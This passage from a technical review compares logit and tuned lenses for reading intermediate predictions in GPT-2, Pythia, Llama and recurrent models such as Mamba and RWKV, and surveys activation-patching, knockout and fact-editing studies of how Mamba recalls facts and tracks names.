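| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.9% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| Never | – | – | 53.0% |

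The choice of lens matters most for tokens predicted early. After layer 1, the tuned lens predicts 9% of tokens correctly, which the logit lens exceeds only at layer 7. The tuned lens reaches half of the final accuracy (19.5%) at layer 8, and the logit lens does so at layer 9. A paper about easy tokens could therefore report that the lenses differ by six layers, while a paper about the average token would report a difference of one.

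With both lenses, accuracy rises steeply from layer 8 to layer 10, by five to seven percentage points per layer. This rise is better evidence about GPT-2 Small than either lens's figure for a single early layer because it doesn't depend on the choice of lens, but it still comes from one small model and one kind of text.

Balogh doesn't give the first-time shares for the logit lens, but the logit-lens accuracies set an upper limit on them. The first two values in that column add up to 3.7%, so at most 3.7% of tokens can have ranked first by layer 1. With the tuned lens, 9.7% of tokens had done so, about a fifth of those that ever rank first.

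Given the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it was the", a model continues with "worst". *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) applies each lens to what individual parts of a layer add to the stream. With the logit lens, contributions related to "worst" were recognizable only in the last three layers, 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, they were recognizable six layers earlier, in layer 3, where a feed-forward unit already promotes "worst". Another unit in layer 5 reads as "opposite". However, "worst" itself ranked first only in the final layers.

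The choice of lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open models can be used to explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis of yes-or-no questions with tuned lenses. The results on 100 prompts didn't change significantly, though this was an exploratory check with a single training run. The analysis also used one token for each of the two answers, so bias toward other tokens in the vocabulary matters less than in a search for the first top-1 layer.

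The advantage of the tuned lens also varies between model families. Belrose and colleagues used layer-by-layer readings from Pythia 12B to detect prompts that had a planted instruction to print a wrong answer. On five of nine tasks, the tuned lens detected these prompts almost perfectly, while the logit lens mostly did worse. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, repeated the test on GPT-2 and Llama 3 models and found that the logit lens did about as well on those five tasks. They suggest that the large gap was specific to Pythia.

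### Can the lens run ahead of the model?

The tuned lens is trained on the model's final output, which includes the work of every later layer. A lens for layer 5 might therefore learn to predict what layers 6 to 12 will do and show an answer that the model hasn't computed yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this as a limitation and warns that the readings may hide intermediate steps. Pettyjohn and colleagues write that the developers of the Jacobian lens also observed that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" of intermediate representations.

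The first row of the GPT-2 Small table supports this worry. Before layer 1, the state contains only the current token and its position. The logit lens predicts 0.7% of next tokens correctly at that point, and the tuned lens predicts 3.5%. The extra correct predictions must come from the tuned lens's map, which has learned from many outputs which tokens tend to follow which. So some of the tuned lens's early accuracy comes from its own training, and there is no clear way to tell how much of that contribution remains at layer 3 or 6.

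Belrose and colleagues reply that their loss does not reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. A probe trained on correct answers could pick up facts that are absent from the model, but the lens is trained on the model's own output. This is a good answer to a worry about outside knowledge, but the objection here is about timing. At layer 5, the model may not yet have used knowledge that it has by layer 12.

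A stronger reply is that the lens at layer 5 takes only the state after layer 5 as input. If two prompts produce the same state at that position, the lens must give them the same prediction, even if later layers would distinguish them by attending to other words. The lens can approximate the effect of later layers only as far as a single affine map can predict it from that state. It can easily capture a general trend, such as "York" after "New", but it cannot capture a result that depends on information still stored at another position.

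There is also evidence that the readings don't simply copy the output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose true next-token probabilities can be calculated. The tuned lenses were not trained on these probabilities, yet in Gemma 4 E4B, readings from early to middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the final output was. A lens that only copied the output would be unlikely to be more accurate than the output itself.

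Belrose and colleagues found something similar when they gave BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing wrongly answered examples. Accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The lens therefore recovered useful information from the middle states that didn't reach the output.

Both results show that a tuned lens can reveal an intermediate prediction that differs from the final one, but they don't rule out that it shows the final answer too early on other prompts. The tuned lens finds the first layer from which a fixed affine map can produce the correct token, while the logit lens finds the first layer where the model's own output layer, applied directly, ranks that token first. When these two layers are far apart, only an intervention could show what the layers between them contribute.

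### How stable are trained lenses?

Unlike the logit lens, a tuned lens also depends on how it was trained. Pettyjohn and colleagues studied this while extending trained lenses from models of at most 20 billion parameters to Llama-3.3-70B. Instead of a full matrix, which would have 67 million entries for that model, they learned a correction to the identity matrix, built from two narrow matrices with about one million entries in total. They also saved memory by calculating the KL divergence on a subset of the vocabulary. These savings let them train 482 lenses for the 70B model, six per layer plus two more. They also ran the method on a 405B model, but for only eight training steps, too few to show whether those lenses are useful.

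On GPT-2 Small, the team compared lenses with different numbers of adjustable entries. A low-rank lens with as many entries as the full version matched the model's output about as well, with an average KL divergence of 0.539 compared with 0.543 for the full version. But the two lenses had the same top-ranked token at only 79% of positions, averaged over the layers. For the smaller lens they recommend, agreement with the full version was 89% at the last layer and 57% at the first. Lenses of similar overall quality can therefore differ on the layer where a token first ranks top, especially early in the network.

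The team also compared prediction depth, which is another name for the saturation layer. They used multiple-choice prompts and took the full lens as the reference:

| | Within one layer of the full lens | Rank correlation with the full lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, low-rank lenses | 69–77% | not given |
| GPT-2 Small, logit lens | 45% | −0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B, low-rank lenses | 31–38% | about 0.53 |
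| Llama-3-8B, logit lens | 25% | 0.24 |

In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, the full lens settled on the final prediction four to five layers earlier on average than the low-rank ones. This fits the idea that a lens with more parameters can predict the output from earlier layers. But the full lens was also trained on the complete KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its size from that of its loss. The 70B model had no full lens for comparison, because training one at all 482 points would have needed too much memory.

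According to Pettyjohn and colleagues, prediction depth is among the last readings to stabilize during training and among the most sensitive to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They report how other readings vary between seeds, but not prediction depth. In GPT-2 Small, the average KL divergence from the output barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 over three seeds. In Llama-3-8B, three types of lens with three seeds each all picked the same attention head as the one most associated with toxic words.

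Readings of position varied much more. For questions that require combining two facts, the team compared prompts that state the connecting fact with prompts that leave it out, and used the lens to find the layer where this most affected the answer's probability. The layers, numbered from 0 to 31, were as follows:

| Lens for Llama-3-8B | Layer chosen with three seeds |
|---|---|
| Full | 22, 24 and 31 |
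| Low-rank, loss from the most probable tokens only | 31 twice, 10 once |
| Low-rank, loss also from sampled less probable tokens | 18 or 19 each time |

The layer found with the full lens moved by nine layers, although the model and the questions stayed the same. Part of the shift may come from choosing the highest point of a curve, which can move a long way when the curve is nearly flat. The first top-1 layer is similarly unstable when two tokens have almost the same score. A paper that reports such a layer from a trained lens should therefore train the lens with several seeds. A difference of a few layers between two such papers may come from the lenses alone.

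## Mamba and RWKV: the same readings on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested the tuned lens on two families of recurrent language models, which need a fixed amount of memory regardless of text length. They trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for an RWKV-v4 model with 3 billion. An RWKV layer has two parts, like a Transformer layer. One mixes information between positions, using a form of attention that can run as a recurrence, and the other processes each position separately, much like a feed-forward network.

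The team followed the original tuned-lens procedure as closely as possible and trained the lenses on part of the Pile's validation set. All the models compared, including the Pythia Transformers, were trained on the Pile, so differences between the lenses don't come from different training text.

### Perplexity at each depth

Paulo and colleagues compared the models by the perplexity of their lens readings. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the lens gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of one in a thousand over the text.

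In the recurrent models, as in Transformers, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. With the logit lens, Mamba and RWKV-v4 had similar perplexity in the later layers, but Mamba's was much higher in the early ones. At each of several model sizes, the tuned lens for Mamba had higher perplexity than those for RWKV-v4 and Pythia at the same relative depth.

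Paulo and colleagues published these results as curves of average prediction quality, which can't be used to find the layer where the correct token first becomes the top prediction. If a layer raises the correct token's probability from 0.1% to 2%, perplexity falls steeply, but the token may still rank twentieth. The curves show that Mamba's middle states give less accurate predictions than Pythia's at the same relative depth, at least when read through an affine map.

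### Why residual blocks are enough

The logit lens drops the later layers' updates and the tuned lens approximates their average effect, so neither depends on whether attention or a recurrence computes those updates. Paulo and colleagues therefore argue that the method needs only pre-norm residual blocks. As a precedent, they cite Alain and Bengio, who in 2016 used linear probes to extract predictions from the middle layers of image classifiers with residual connections.

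A lens can be applied to any model with residual blocks, but the results aren't always readable. The logit lens fails on most layers of GPT-Neo, for example, even though that model also has pre-norm blocks. It was therefore unclear whether a recurrent model's middle states would be close enough to the output format, and the falling perplexity curves are the evidence that a tuned lens can decode them.

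### Why Mamba's early layers return the input token

When Paulo and colleagues applied a tuned lens to Mamba-130M, the top tokens in the early layers were the input tokens. They attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does. Pythia and RWKV-v4 use separate matrices.

With tied matrices, the starting state is the input token's embedding, and the unembedding column for that token is the same vector. Its logit is therefore the dot product of the vector with itself, which is its squared length:

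$$z_a = e_a \cdot e_a = \|e_a\|^2$$

Another token $b$ gets $e_a \cdot e_b$, which is smaller unless $e_b$ is long and points in a similar direction. Suppose the embeddings are (3, 1) for "is", (1, 2) for "Rome" and (2, −1) for "the", and that the current input token is "is". Leaving out normalization, the logits are:

| State | "is" | "Rome" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the embedding of "is" | 10 | 5 | 5 |
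| (2, 2), after adding (−1, 1) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| (1, 3), after adding (−2, 2) | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The input token, "is", ranks first before any layer has run. An update of (−1, 1) points towards "Rome" but is too small to change the ranking. "Rome" ranks first only after an update twice that size. With separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the unembedding column for "is" could be, for example, (−1, 2). Its initial logit would then be −1, so it would not automatically start in first place.

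Tying explains why the input token ranks first at the start, but it doesn't determine how long the token stays there. In GPT-2, the input token usually loses first place after one layer. In BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M, which also tie their matrices, Belrose and colleagues often found it on top in more than half the layers. Mamba-2 is more like GPT-2. *Density Field State Space Models* reports that the top tokens for factual prompts included "is" at layer 1, probably because many of the prompts ended with that word, and were fragments such as "undle" by layer 3. As in the small example, the difference between models may depend on how large the first updates are compared with the embedding.

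Tying is a less certain explanation for Mamba's higher perplexity under the tuned lens. The lens has a full matrix for each layer, which can map the input token's embedding to a different vector. This works to some extent in GPT-2 Small, where Balogh found that the tuned lens beat the logit lens even on the starting vector. Tying could still matter because the lens's training begins with the identity matrix, so a tied model's lens initially predicts the input token, and training has to correct this. But Mamba might also just form its predictions at a later relative depth. Paulo and colleagues present tying as a hypothesis, and testing it would require two versions of one model, one with tied matrices and one with separate matrices.

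A partial remedy for measurements of the first top-1 layer is to leave the current input token out of the ranking, except where it is also the correct next token, and to report the results with and without this change. If a difference between Mamba and Pythia disappears when the input token is left out, it probably comes from the tied matrices.

### Two Mamba layers for one Transformer layer

A Mamba layer has one block where a Transformer layer has two, so Mamba 1.4B has 48 layers and Pythia-1.4B has 24. If the correct token first becomes the top prediction at layer 16 in both, it appears two thirds of the way through Pythia but a third of the way through Mamba.

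Some evidence suggests that relative depth is a sensible way to match layers between Transformers and Mamba models. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia-160M, a Transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Many features respond to a recognizable pattern, such as the phrase "more or less". For each Pythia feature, the paper searches all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlates best with it over a million tokens.

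The best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features averaged 0.68, not far below the 0.73 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. A feature from layer $\ell$ of Pythia most often had its best match around layer $2\ell$ of Mamba. For example, the feature for "more or less" was in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba. Other pairs fit this pattern less well, such as a feature related to books and other works, which was in layer 7 of Pythia and layer 19 of Mamba. Matching layers by relative depth therefore seems reasonable on average, but it can be off by several layers for a single behaviour.

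The factor of two doesn't hold for every state-space model. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied a Mamba-3 model with 1.5 billion parameters and only 24 blocks, as well as Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid with 52 blocks. Of those 52, 23 are Mamba-2 blocks, and the rest contain either attention or a mixture of experts, a feed-forward network in which only some parts run for each token. Successive steps along Nemotron-3.5's depth axis can therefore be different kinds of computation.

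Mamba 1.4B has 48 layers and Pythia-1.4B has 24, so the correct token has twice as many chances to rank first briefly by accident in Mamba. This can make Mamba's first top-1 layer look too early. Reading Mamba only after every second layer would remove this difference by giving both models 24 readings.

The software can add another error. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that the widely used Hugging Face library records Mamba's hidden states after each block but Pythia's before each block. The fifth recorded state therefore comes after five blocks in Mamba and after four in Pythia. Comparing the two lists entry by entry misaligns the models by one layer, or about 4% of Pythia-1.4B's depth.

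### Answer ranks in a compressed Mamba-2

*Density Field State Space Models*, a June 2026 preprint by a single researcher, tracks the correct answer's rank through the 48 layers of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. The preprint is mainly about compression. Its author reduced the model's main weight matrices to one bit per weight, added a small correction, and trained the result to imitate the original. The lens readings come from this compressed model, which is much worse than the original at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 49.2 compared with 14.3.

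For "The capital of France is", the rank of "Paris" went through three stages:

| Layers (numbered from 0) | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | gets worse |
| 15–31 | improves rapidly |
| 35–47 | stays between 2 and 5 |

The preprint describes the same progression for its other prompts. The correct answer reached rank 1 in only one of them, "Two plus two equals four", at layer 31, two thirds of the way through the model. The capital-city answers levelled off at ranks 3 to 5.

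The preprint shows these trajectories for a few representative prompts and doesn't state how many were tested with the lens. Its 445 factual prompts belong to a separate analysis of how the model groups questions by category. The author concludes from the one success that arithmetic is the model's strongest factual ability, but a single sum can't support this. "Two plus two equals four" is also a stock phrase, which the model could complete without calculating.

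The model may retrieve the right city even when the capital's name doesn't rank first. At layers 27 and 33, the top tokens for factual prompts include "located", which is a valid continuation of "The capital of France is". "Paris" could therefore be the highest-ranked city and still rank below such words. Ranking it only against other cities would show whether the model has picked the right one. Compression also doesn't fully explain the ranks, since the original model failed to rank city names first too.

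At layer 3, the hidden state contained information about the prompt that the logit lens didn't show. The lens gave meaningless fragments, but a simple classifier that assigned each state to the category with the nearest average state identified the question's category with 94% accuracy. Some of this accuracy probably comes from wording, because the questions in several categories share a template, and the author found that early grouping follows the template more than the meaning.

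The author argues that these layers work in an abstract space with no connection to the vocabulary, and that drift doesn't cause the failure. The logit-lens readings can't confirm this, because a state that encodes likely next words in a rotated format would also give meaningless tokens. A tuned lens could help distinguish the two explanations, because its affine map can undo a rotation.

### Reading the recurrent state

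All the lens readings so far come from the residual stream, but a state-space model carries information about earlier text forward in its recurrent state, which is much larger. A Mamba layer has twice as many channels as the stream has coordinates, and it stores $N$ numbers for each channel. *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) gives $N$ as 16 for Mamba-1 and as 64, 256 or more for Mamba-2. One Mamba-1 layer therefore stores 32 times as many numbers as the residual stream has at one position. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, where $N$ is 128, the factor is 256.

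Wang and Reid built a lens for this state. They measured how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when one number in the recurrent state changes slightly, and averaged these derivatives over 1,000 Wikipedia texts. The averages form a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer, which converts the recurrent state $s_\ell$ into the format of the final layer. The model's own normalization and unembedding then turn the result into logits:

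$$\mathrm{StateLens}(s_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, s_\ell)\, W_U$$

This is the Jacobian lens applied to the recurrent state. Its main version includes the effects that the state has through later positions.

They tested the lenses on prompts that require an intermediate concept the text doesn't name. One prompt is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", where the concept is "Seattle" and the answer is "Canada". For each concept, they took the best rank it reached at any layer. The score is 1 for rank 1, about 0.5 for rank 10 and 0 for rank 100 or worse, averaged over the prompts in each group. The results for Mamba-2 2.7B and Pythia-2.8B were:

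| Prompts | Pythia, logit lens | Mamba-2, logit lens | Mamba-2, Jacobian lens on the stream | Mamba-2, lens on the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-step questions | 0.296 | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Multilingual | 0.214 | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 |
| Order of operations | 0.583 | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Poetry | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| Association | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 |
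| Typing errors | 0.287 | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 |

For Mamba-2, the recurrent state gave the best score on all six groups and also beat the tuned lens on the residual stream on all of them. Wang and Reid tested whether the state's size alone could explain this by shuffling its entries before the reading, and the scores dropped to between 0.02 and 0.16. The evidence is weak for poetry, where the score was 0.10 without shuffling and 0.05 with it.

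On the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" ranked first in Mamba-2's recurrent state at block 28 from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" was also readable at the end of "Needle", but it fell outside the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border". It reappeared at the last token, ranking first at a later block. Someone reading only the stream might conclude that the model had dropped the city and worked it out again.

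The opposite also happens. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the top 100 in the recurrent state. Mamba-2 still gave the correct month number, 5. These two examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common either pattern is. In Mamba-2, scaling the two readings to the same length and adding them gave a higher score than either alone on five of the six groups, so each contains something the other lacks.

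In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, readings for multi-step, multilingual and arithmetic prompts also tended to be best at an earlier layer in the recurrent state than in the residual stream. Prompts with typing errors often showed the reverse. A first top-1 layer measured on Mamba's residual stream may therefore come after the layer where the concept first becomes readable in the recurrent state. Testing whether the model uses what the lens finds there requires interventions.

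Transformers also store information outside the stream at the current position, but it is easier to inspect. Attention reads keys and values computed from the residual streams at earlier positions, and researchers can apply a lens to those streams directly. A Mamba layer blends all the earlier text into one state, so there is no single earlier position to inspect. When Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words, about seven of the earlier words appeared among the top five tokens of the recurrent-state lens at one layer or another, in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. With the Jacobian lens on Pythia's residual stream, about two did. This doesn't mean that Pythia remembers less, since its attention can still read every word on the list.

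Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often writes a token's information into its recurrent state only at the next position, because its short convolution brings in the preceding tokens. A reading taken exactly at a name may therefore miss information about that name.

### The missing matched comparison

No published study appears to have measured the first top-1 layer on the same prompts in a Transformer and a state-space model of matched size, though other quantities have been compared. Mamba and Pythia would suit such a study because they share a tokenizer and training text and come in similar sizes.

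The table above includes one recurrent model, Mamba-2. Under the logit lens, it scored higher than Pythia on all six groups of prompts, though only barely for typing errors. So the plain lens works no worse on a state-space model than on a Transformer of about the same size, at least for finding intermediate concepts. But the score uses the best rank at any layer, which favors Mamba-2 because it has twice as many layers, and it doesn't show which layer that rank came from. Mamba-2 was also better at answering questions, with 25 right on a separate set of 90 two-step questions, compared with 19 for Pythia.

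*Refit the Probe* does compare positions, but with probes. Its authors trained probes on Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B to predict the state of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed:

| Probe predicts | Pythia-1.4B, best layer | Mamba-1.4B, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items on the stack | 3 of 24 | 24 of 49 |
| Item on top | 7 of 24 | 27 of 49 |

The best layer for a probe is at relative depths of 0.13 and 0.29 in Pythia, and 0.49 and 0.55 in Mamba. This seems to conflict with the finding that matching features sit at similar relative depths. But the evidence is weak because it comes from two tasks and two random seeds, and the best layer can shift a long way when neighbouring layers score almost the same. A probe's best layer also isn't the layer where an answer becomes the top prediction.

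The choice of text could also produce a false difference between architectures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used the logit lens to measure where predictions converge in five Pythia models. Rare tokens converged later than very frequent ones, by 0.4 layers in the smallest model and by 7 layers (29% of depth) in Pythia-1.4B. The delay also appeared with tuned lenses. If a comparison tested Mamba on text with more rare tokens, the resulting delay could easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

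*Refit the Probe* reports a false alarm of this kind from its own experiments. At first, a probe on one Pythia model scored near chance and a probe on one Mamba model scored 0.81, which suggested that the architectures represent the stack differently. But the two models were not equally good at the task. When models had similar task accuracy, the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.87 on both architectures. A comparison of first top-1 layers should therefore use questions that both models answer correctly.

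## Factual recall and name tracking in Mamba: readings against interventions

A lens or probe can show that a hidden state contains an answer, but not which layers produced it. The answer may have come from another position, or the model may not use it at that layer. Measuring what a layer contributes requires interventions such as activation patching. Researchers have applied these to facts, names and simple counting tasks in Mamba since 2024. The experiments on facts and names didn't include a vocabulary lens, so they only indicate where a lens should find the answer.

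### Patching one fact

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied activation patching to Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 layers. One of their prompts is "Michael Jordan professionally played", which should continue with "basketball". The method needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researchers store its hidden states.
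2. In the corrupted run, "Pelé" replaces "Michael Jordan" and the answer becomes "soccer".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Pelé prompt again, but the researchers replace one hidden state with the stored state from the clean run. All later computation continues from the replaced state.

The indirect effect is the share of the lost probability of "basketball" that the patch restores:

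$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, and that patching one state raises it to 0.65. The indirect effect is then 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8.

Patching the last position's state after the last layer always gives an effect of 1, because the output depends only on that state. As with the logit lens, the informative part is how early the effect rises.

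### From the subject to the end of the prompt

Sharma and colleagues averaged the effects over 400 facts of six kinds, such as capital cities and company headquarters. Patching had strong effects at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt ("played") in later layers. The effect at the last token of the prompt was almost zero up to layer 46, then jumped to 1.

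So for the first 72% of the layers, the state at "played" contains almost nothing about Jordan that the model uses. A lens reading at that position probably can't distinguish "basketball" from "soccer" as the answer before about layer 47. Both words could still rise in rank earlier, because "professionally played" suggests a sport. Similarly, the early rise of "Paris" in the compressed Mamba-2 model could partly be a general rise in the rank of city names.

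Patching alone doesn't show which layers retrieve the fact. If patching works at "Jordan" after layer 5, any later layer could have retrieved the sport from the patched state. Sharma and colleagues therefore patched the subject's last token while holding the later updates at that position to their values from the corrupted run. This clearly weakened the effect of patches made before layers 27 to 28, but had much less influence on later ones. By about layer 28, the state at "Jordan" seems to contain most of the information the rest of the model needs to predict the sport.

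To find out when the information moves, they replaced a token's input to the convolution and recurrence with an average input, which stops the token from passing its own information to later positions through that layer. They tested this on 700 facts, blocking about ten neighbouring layers at a time, so the layer numbers are approximate:

| What they blocked | Where the answer's probability fell |
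|---|---|
| All subject tokens | Early layers, and again at layers 43–48 |
| Only the subject's last token | Around layers 20–21, and less strongly in later layers |
| Tokens outside the subject | Early middle layers, by up to 50% |

The early drop for the whole subject is expected, because the model first has to combine the tokens of a name such as "Eiffel Tower". The drop at layers 43–48 fits the patching result, where the end of the prompt starts to matter after layer 46. So the fact seems to be available at the subject about 15 layers before it moves to the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a 2023 account of Transformers in which early layers add facts about the subject to its state, and attention later retrieves the relevant one.

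A lens at "Jordan" wouldn't necessarily show "basketball" during those 15 layers, because the model uses that position to predict the word after "Michael Jordan". The answer may still be easy to extract with the right map. For each type of fact, the team built an affine map from the subject's state to the model's final state, using average derivatives over five examples. In Mamba, these maps retrieved more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 types. They did badly on types with many possible answers.

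Each of these maps applies to one type of fact, whereas a tuned lens uses the same map for all text at a given layer. A subject's state could therefore hold the answer in a nearly linear form that neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens would show. However, the derivatives include the effect of the later layers, so a successful map doesn't prove that the subject's state already contains the finished answer.

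### Editing facts, and the comparison with Pythia

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether changing a single weight matrix can replace a fact. They used ROME, a method developed for Transformers that treats a weight matrix $W$ as a store of associations between keys and values. For the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", the key $k$ is the input to the matrix at the subject's last token. ROME searches for a value $v$ that makes the model answer "England" instead of "France", and then adds a rank-one matrix $\Delta$, the product of a column and a row, such that

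$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v$$

The team tried this with three matrices in each layer on 2,000 facts. They scored an edit by whether the model preferred the new answer, still preferred it when they rephrased the prompt, and still gave the right answers for similar subjects. All three matrices scored high over a range of early and middle layers. The output matrix, which maps a block's result back to the residual stream, scored best. Its score fell after about layer 43, which makes sense if the information has left the subject's position by then, because later edits there would miss it.

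Edits succeed across too wide a range of layers to show where the model stores a fact. An edit can work by adding the new answer to the stream at any layer before the transfer, even if the model normally retrieves the answer at a different layer. Sharma and colleagues also cite Hase and colleagues, who found that in Transformers the layers with the strongest patching effects aren't necessarily the best ones to edit.

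Pythia-2.8B, the Transformer used for comparison, gave similar results. Patching had strong effects at the same two positions, and the affine maps worked for 11 types of fact, compared with 10 in Mamba. But the models differ in which components matter at each position. In Pythia, feed-forward outputs have strong effects at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No component of Mamba has strong effects only at the subject. Its recurrence outputs matter mainly at the end, much like attention, and its output matrix matters at both positions. The division between early-to-middle and later layers was also sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

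### Knocking out connections to the last token

When Sharma and colleagues blocked a token, they blocked its influence on every later position. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, instead removed only its influence on the last token. They could do this because the recurrence's output at position $i$ is a sum of contributions from position $i$ and all earlier positions. In the notation used earlier for the recurrence, the weight on the input from an earlier position $j$ is

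$$M_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{t=j+1}^{i} A_t\Big) B_j$$

Zeroing this weight is like zeroing an attention weight in a Transformer. The team did this in nine consecutive layers at a time, using 672 facts that all the models in the main comparison answered correctly. Those models were Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba (a 7-billion-parameter model of the Mamba-1 type) and GPT-2.

| Source of information for the last token | Mamba models | GPT-2 |
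|---|---|---|
| Subject | Important in late middle layers | Important in late middle layers |
| Words that express the relation | Important in later layers | Important in very early layers, then less so |
| First token of the prompt | Little effect | Strong effect |
| The last token itself | Strong effect in later layers of Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, but not Mamba-2 | Little effect |

Llama 3 and Mistral, two other Transformer families, also depended on the subject in late middle layers, and nearly all tested versions depended on the first token. The transfer from the subject is the best-supported pattern because it appeared in every model and agrees with Sharma and colleagues' results for Mamba.

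The two teams' findings about the relation seem to conflict, but both can be true. Sharma and colleagues found that tokens outside the subject are important in Mamba's early middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found a dependence on the relation only in later layers. Information about the relation might first pass between words within the prompt and reach the last token later. Only Sharma and colleagues' method blocks that earlier step.

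The comparison with GPT-2 is harder to interpret because Mamba's convolution can carry information about "Jordan" into the recurrence at "professionally". Knocking out the relation words would then also remove some of the subject's information. When Sharma and colleagues tried to remove single connections, they found that this leakage often let Mamba still use information from the blocked token. Endy and colleagues argue that the simple knockout works well enough, on the grounds that it reproduces patterns known from Transformers. That supports the result for the subject, but some of Mamba's late dependence on relation words could still be due to the convolution.

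When Endy and colleagues removed the last token's contribution to its own recurrence output in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the correct answer's probability rose to nearly 1, even for questions where it had been low. These layers may normally make the prediction less certain by promoting other possible continuations. The intervention might also create states that never occur in normal use and make the model overconfident. The researchers leave the question open. A larger change in probability therefore doesn't always mean that a layer helps to produce the answer.

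They also split the channels of the recurrence by how slowly their memory decays. Knocking out the connections from the subject to the last token in only the slowest third of channels had almost the same effect as knocking them out in every channel, while doing so in the fastest third had little effect. This fits the idea that the recurrence carries the fact across the intervening words.

The nine-layer window, which covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest Mamba-1 model, limits how precisely the method can locate these effects. Smaller windows gave weaker effects but the same overall pattern, with the subject still most important in late middle layers. A nine-layer knockout is too coarse to confirm or refute a difference of only two or three layers in the first top-1 layer.

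### Layer 39 and the missing name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, located a bottleneck at a single layer, layer 39. Their task requires the model to choose among names in the prompt. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the next sentence begins "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right answer is "Lucas", the only name that appears once. They used a Mamba model with 370 million parameters because it was the smallest that did well, with about 96% accuracy. The model has 48 layers numbered from 0, so layer 39 is the fortieth, at a relative depth of 0.83.

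The researchers first changed a name in the prompt and patched the resulting state into the input of one layer at one position, leaving the inputs of the other layers alone. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects on the choice of name. The same two layers stood out when the researchers zeroed the layers' updates one at a time. But they could remove about half of the model's layers with little loss of accuracy by removing them one by one, each time choosing the layer whose removal did the least harm.

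Neither test shows whether a layer moves information between positions or processes it in place. To find out, the researchers fed data from a changed prompt into the convolutions of all layers, so that no layer could pass on the correct information about the names. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it is probably important mainly for what it does within each position.

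The convolution in layer 39 shifts each name forward, so it enters the recurrence one position after it appears in the text. The researchers confirmed this by patching the parts of the convolution separately. Only patching the part that reads the previous position had a large effect. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that Mamba often writes a token into its memory at the next position.

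The input to the recurrence also represents names simply enough that they can be edited. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged this input over 50 to 100 prompts for each name at each name position in the sentence, then subtracted the current name's average and added another name's. This switched the model's preference to the intended name in more than 95% of cases. The averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions, but much less so between those and the last two, where names are repeated.

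So the input to layer 39 already differs between first and repeated mentions. The layer's own convolution can't detect a repeat, because in this model it reaches back only two positions. Some earlier layer must have passed information between the mentions. Layer 39 is a bottleneck for the answer, but it depends on comparisons made by other layers.

The researchers patched layer 39's output at each position and found that only the last position mattered. In a reduced version of the model that kept only the most important connections, cutting the layer's output to all other positions lowered accuracy only slightly, from 85.2% to 83.8%.

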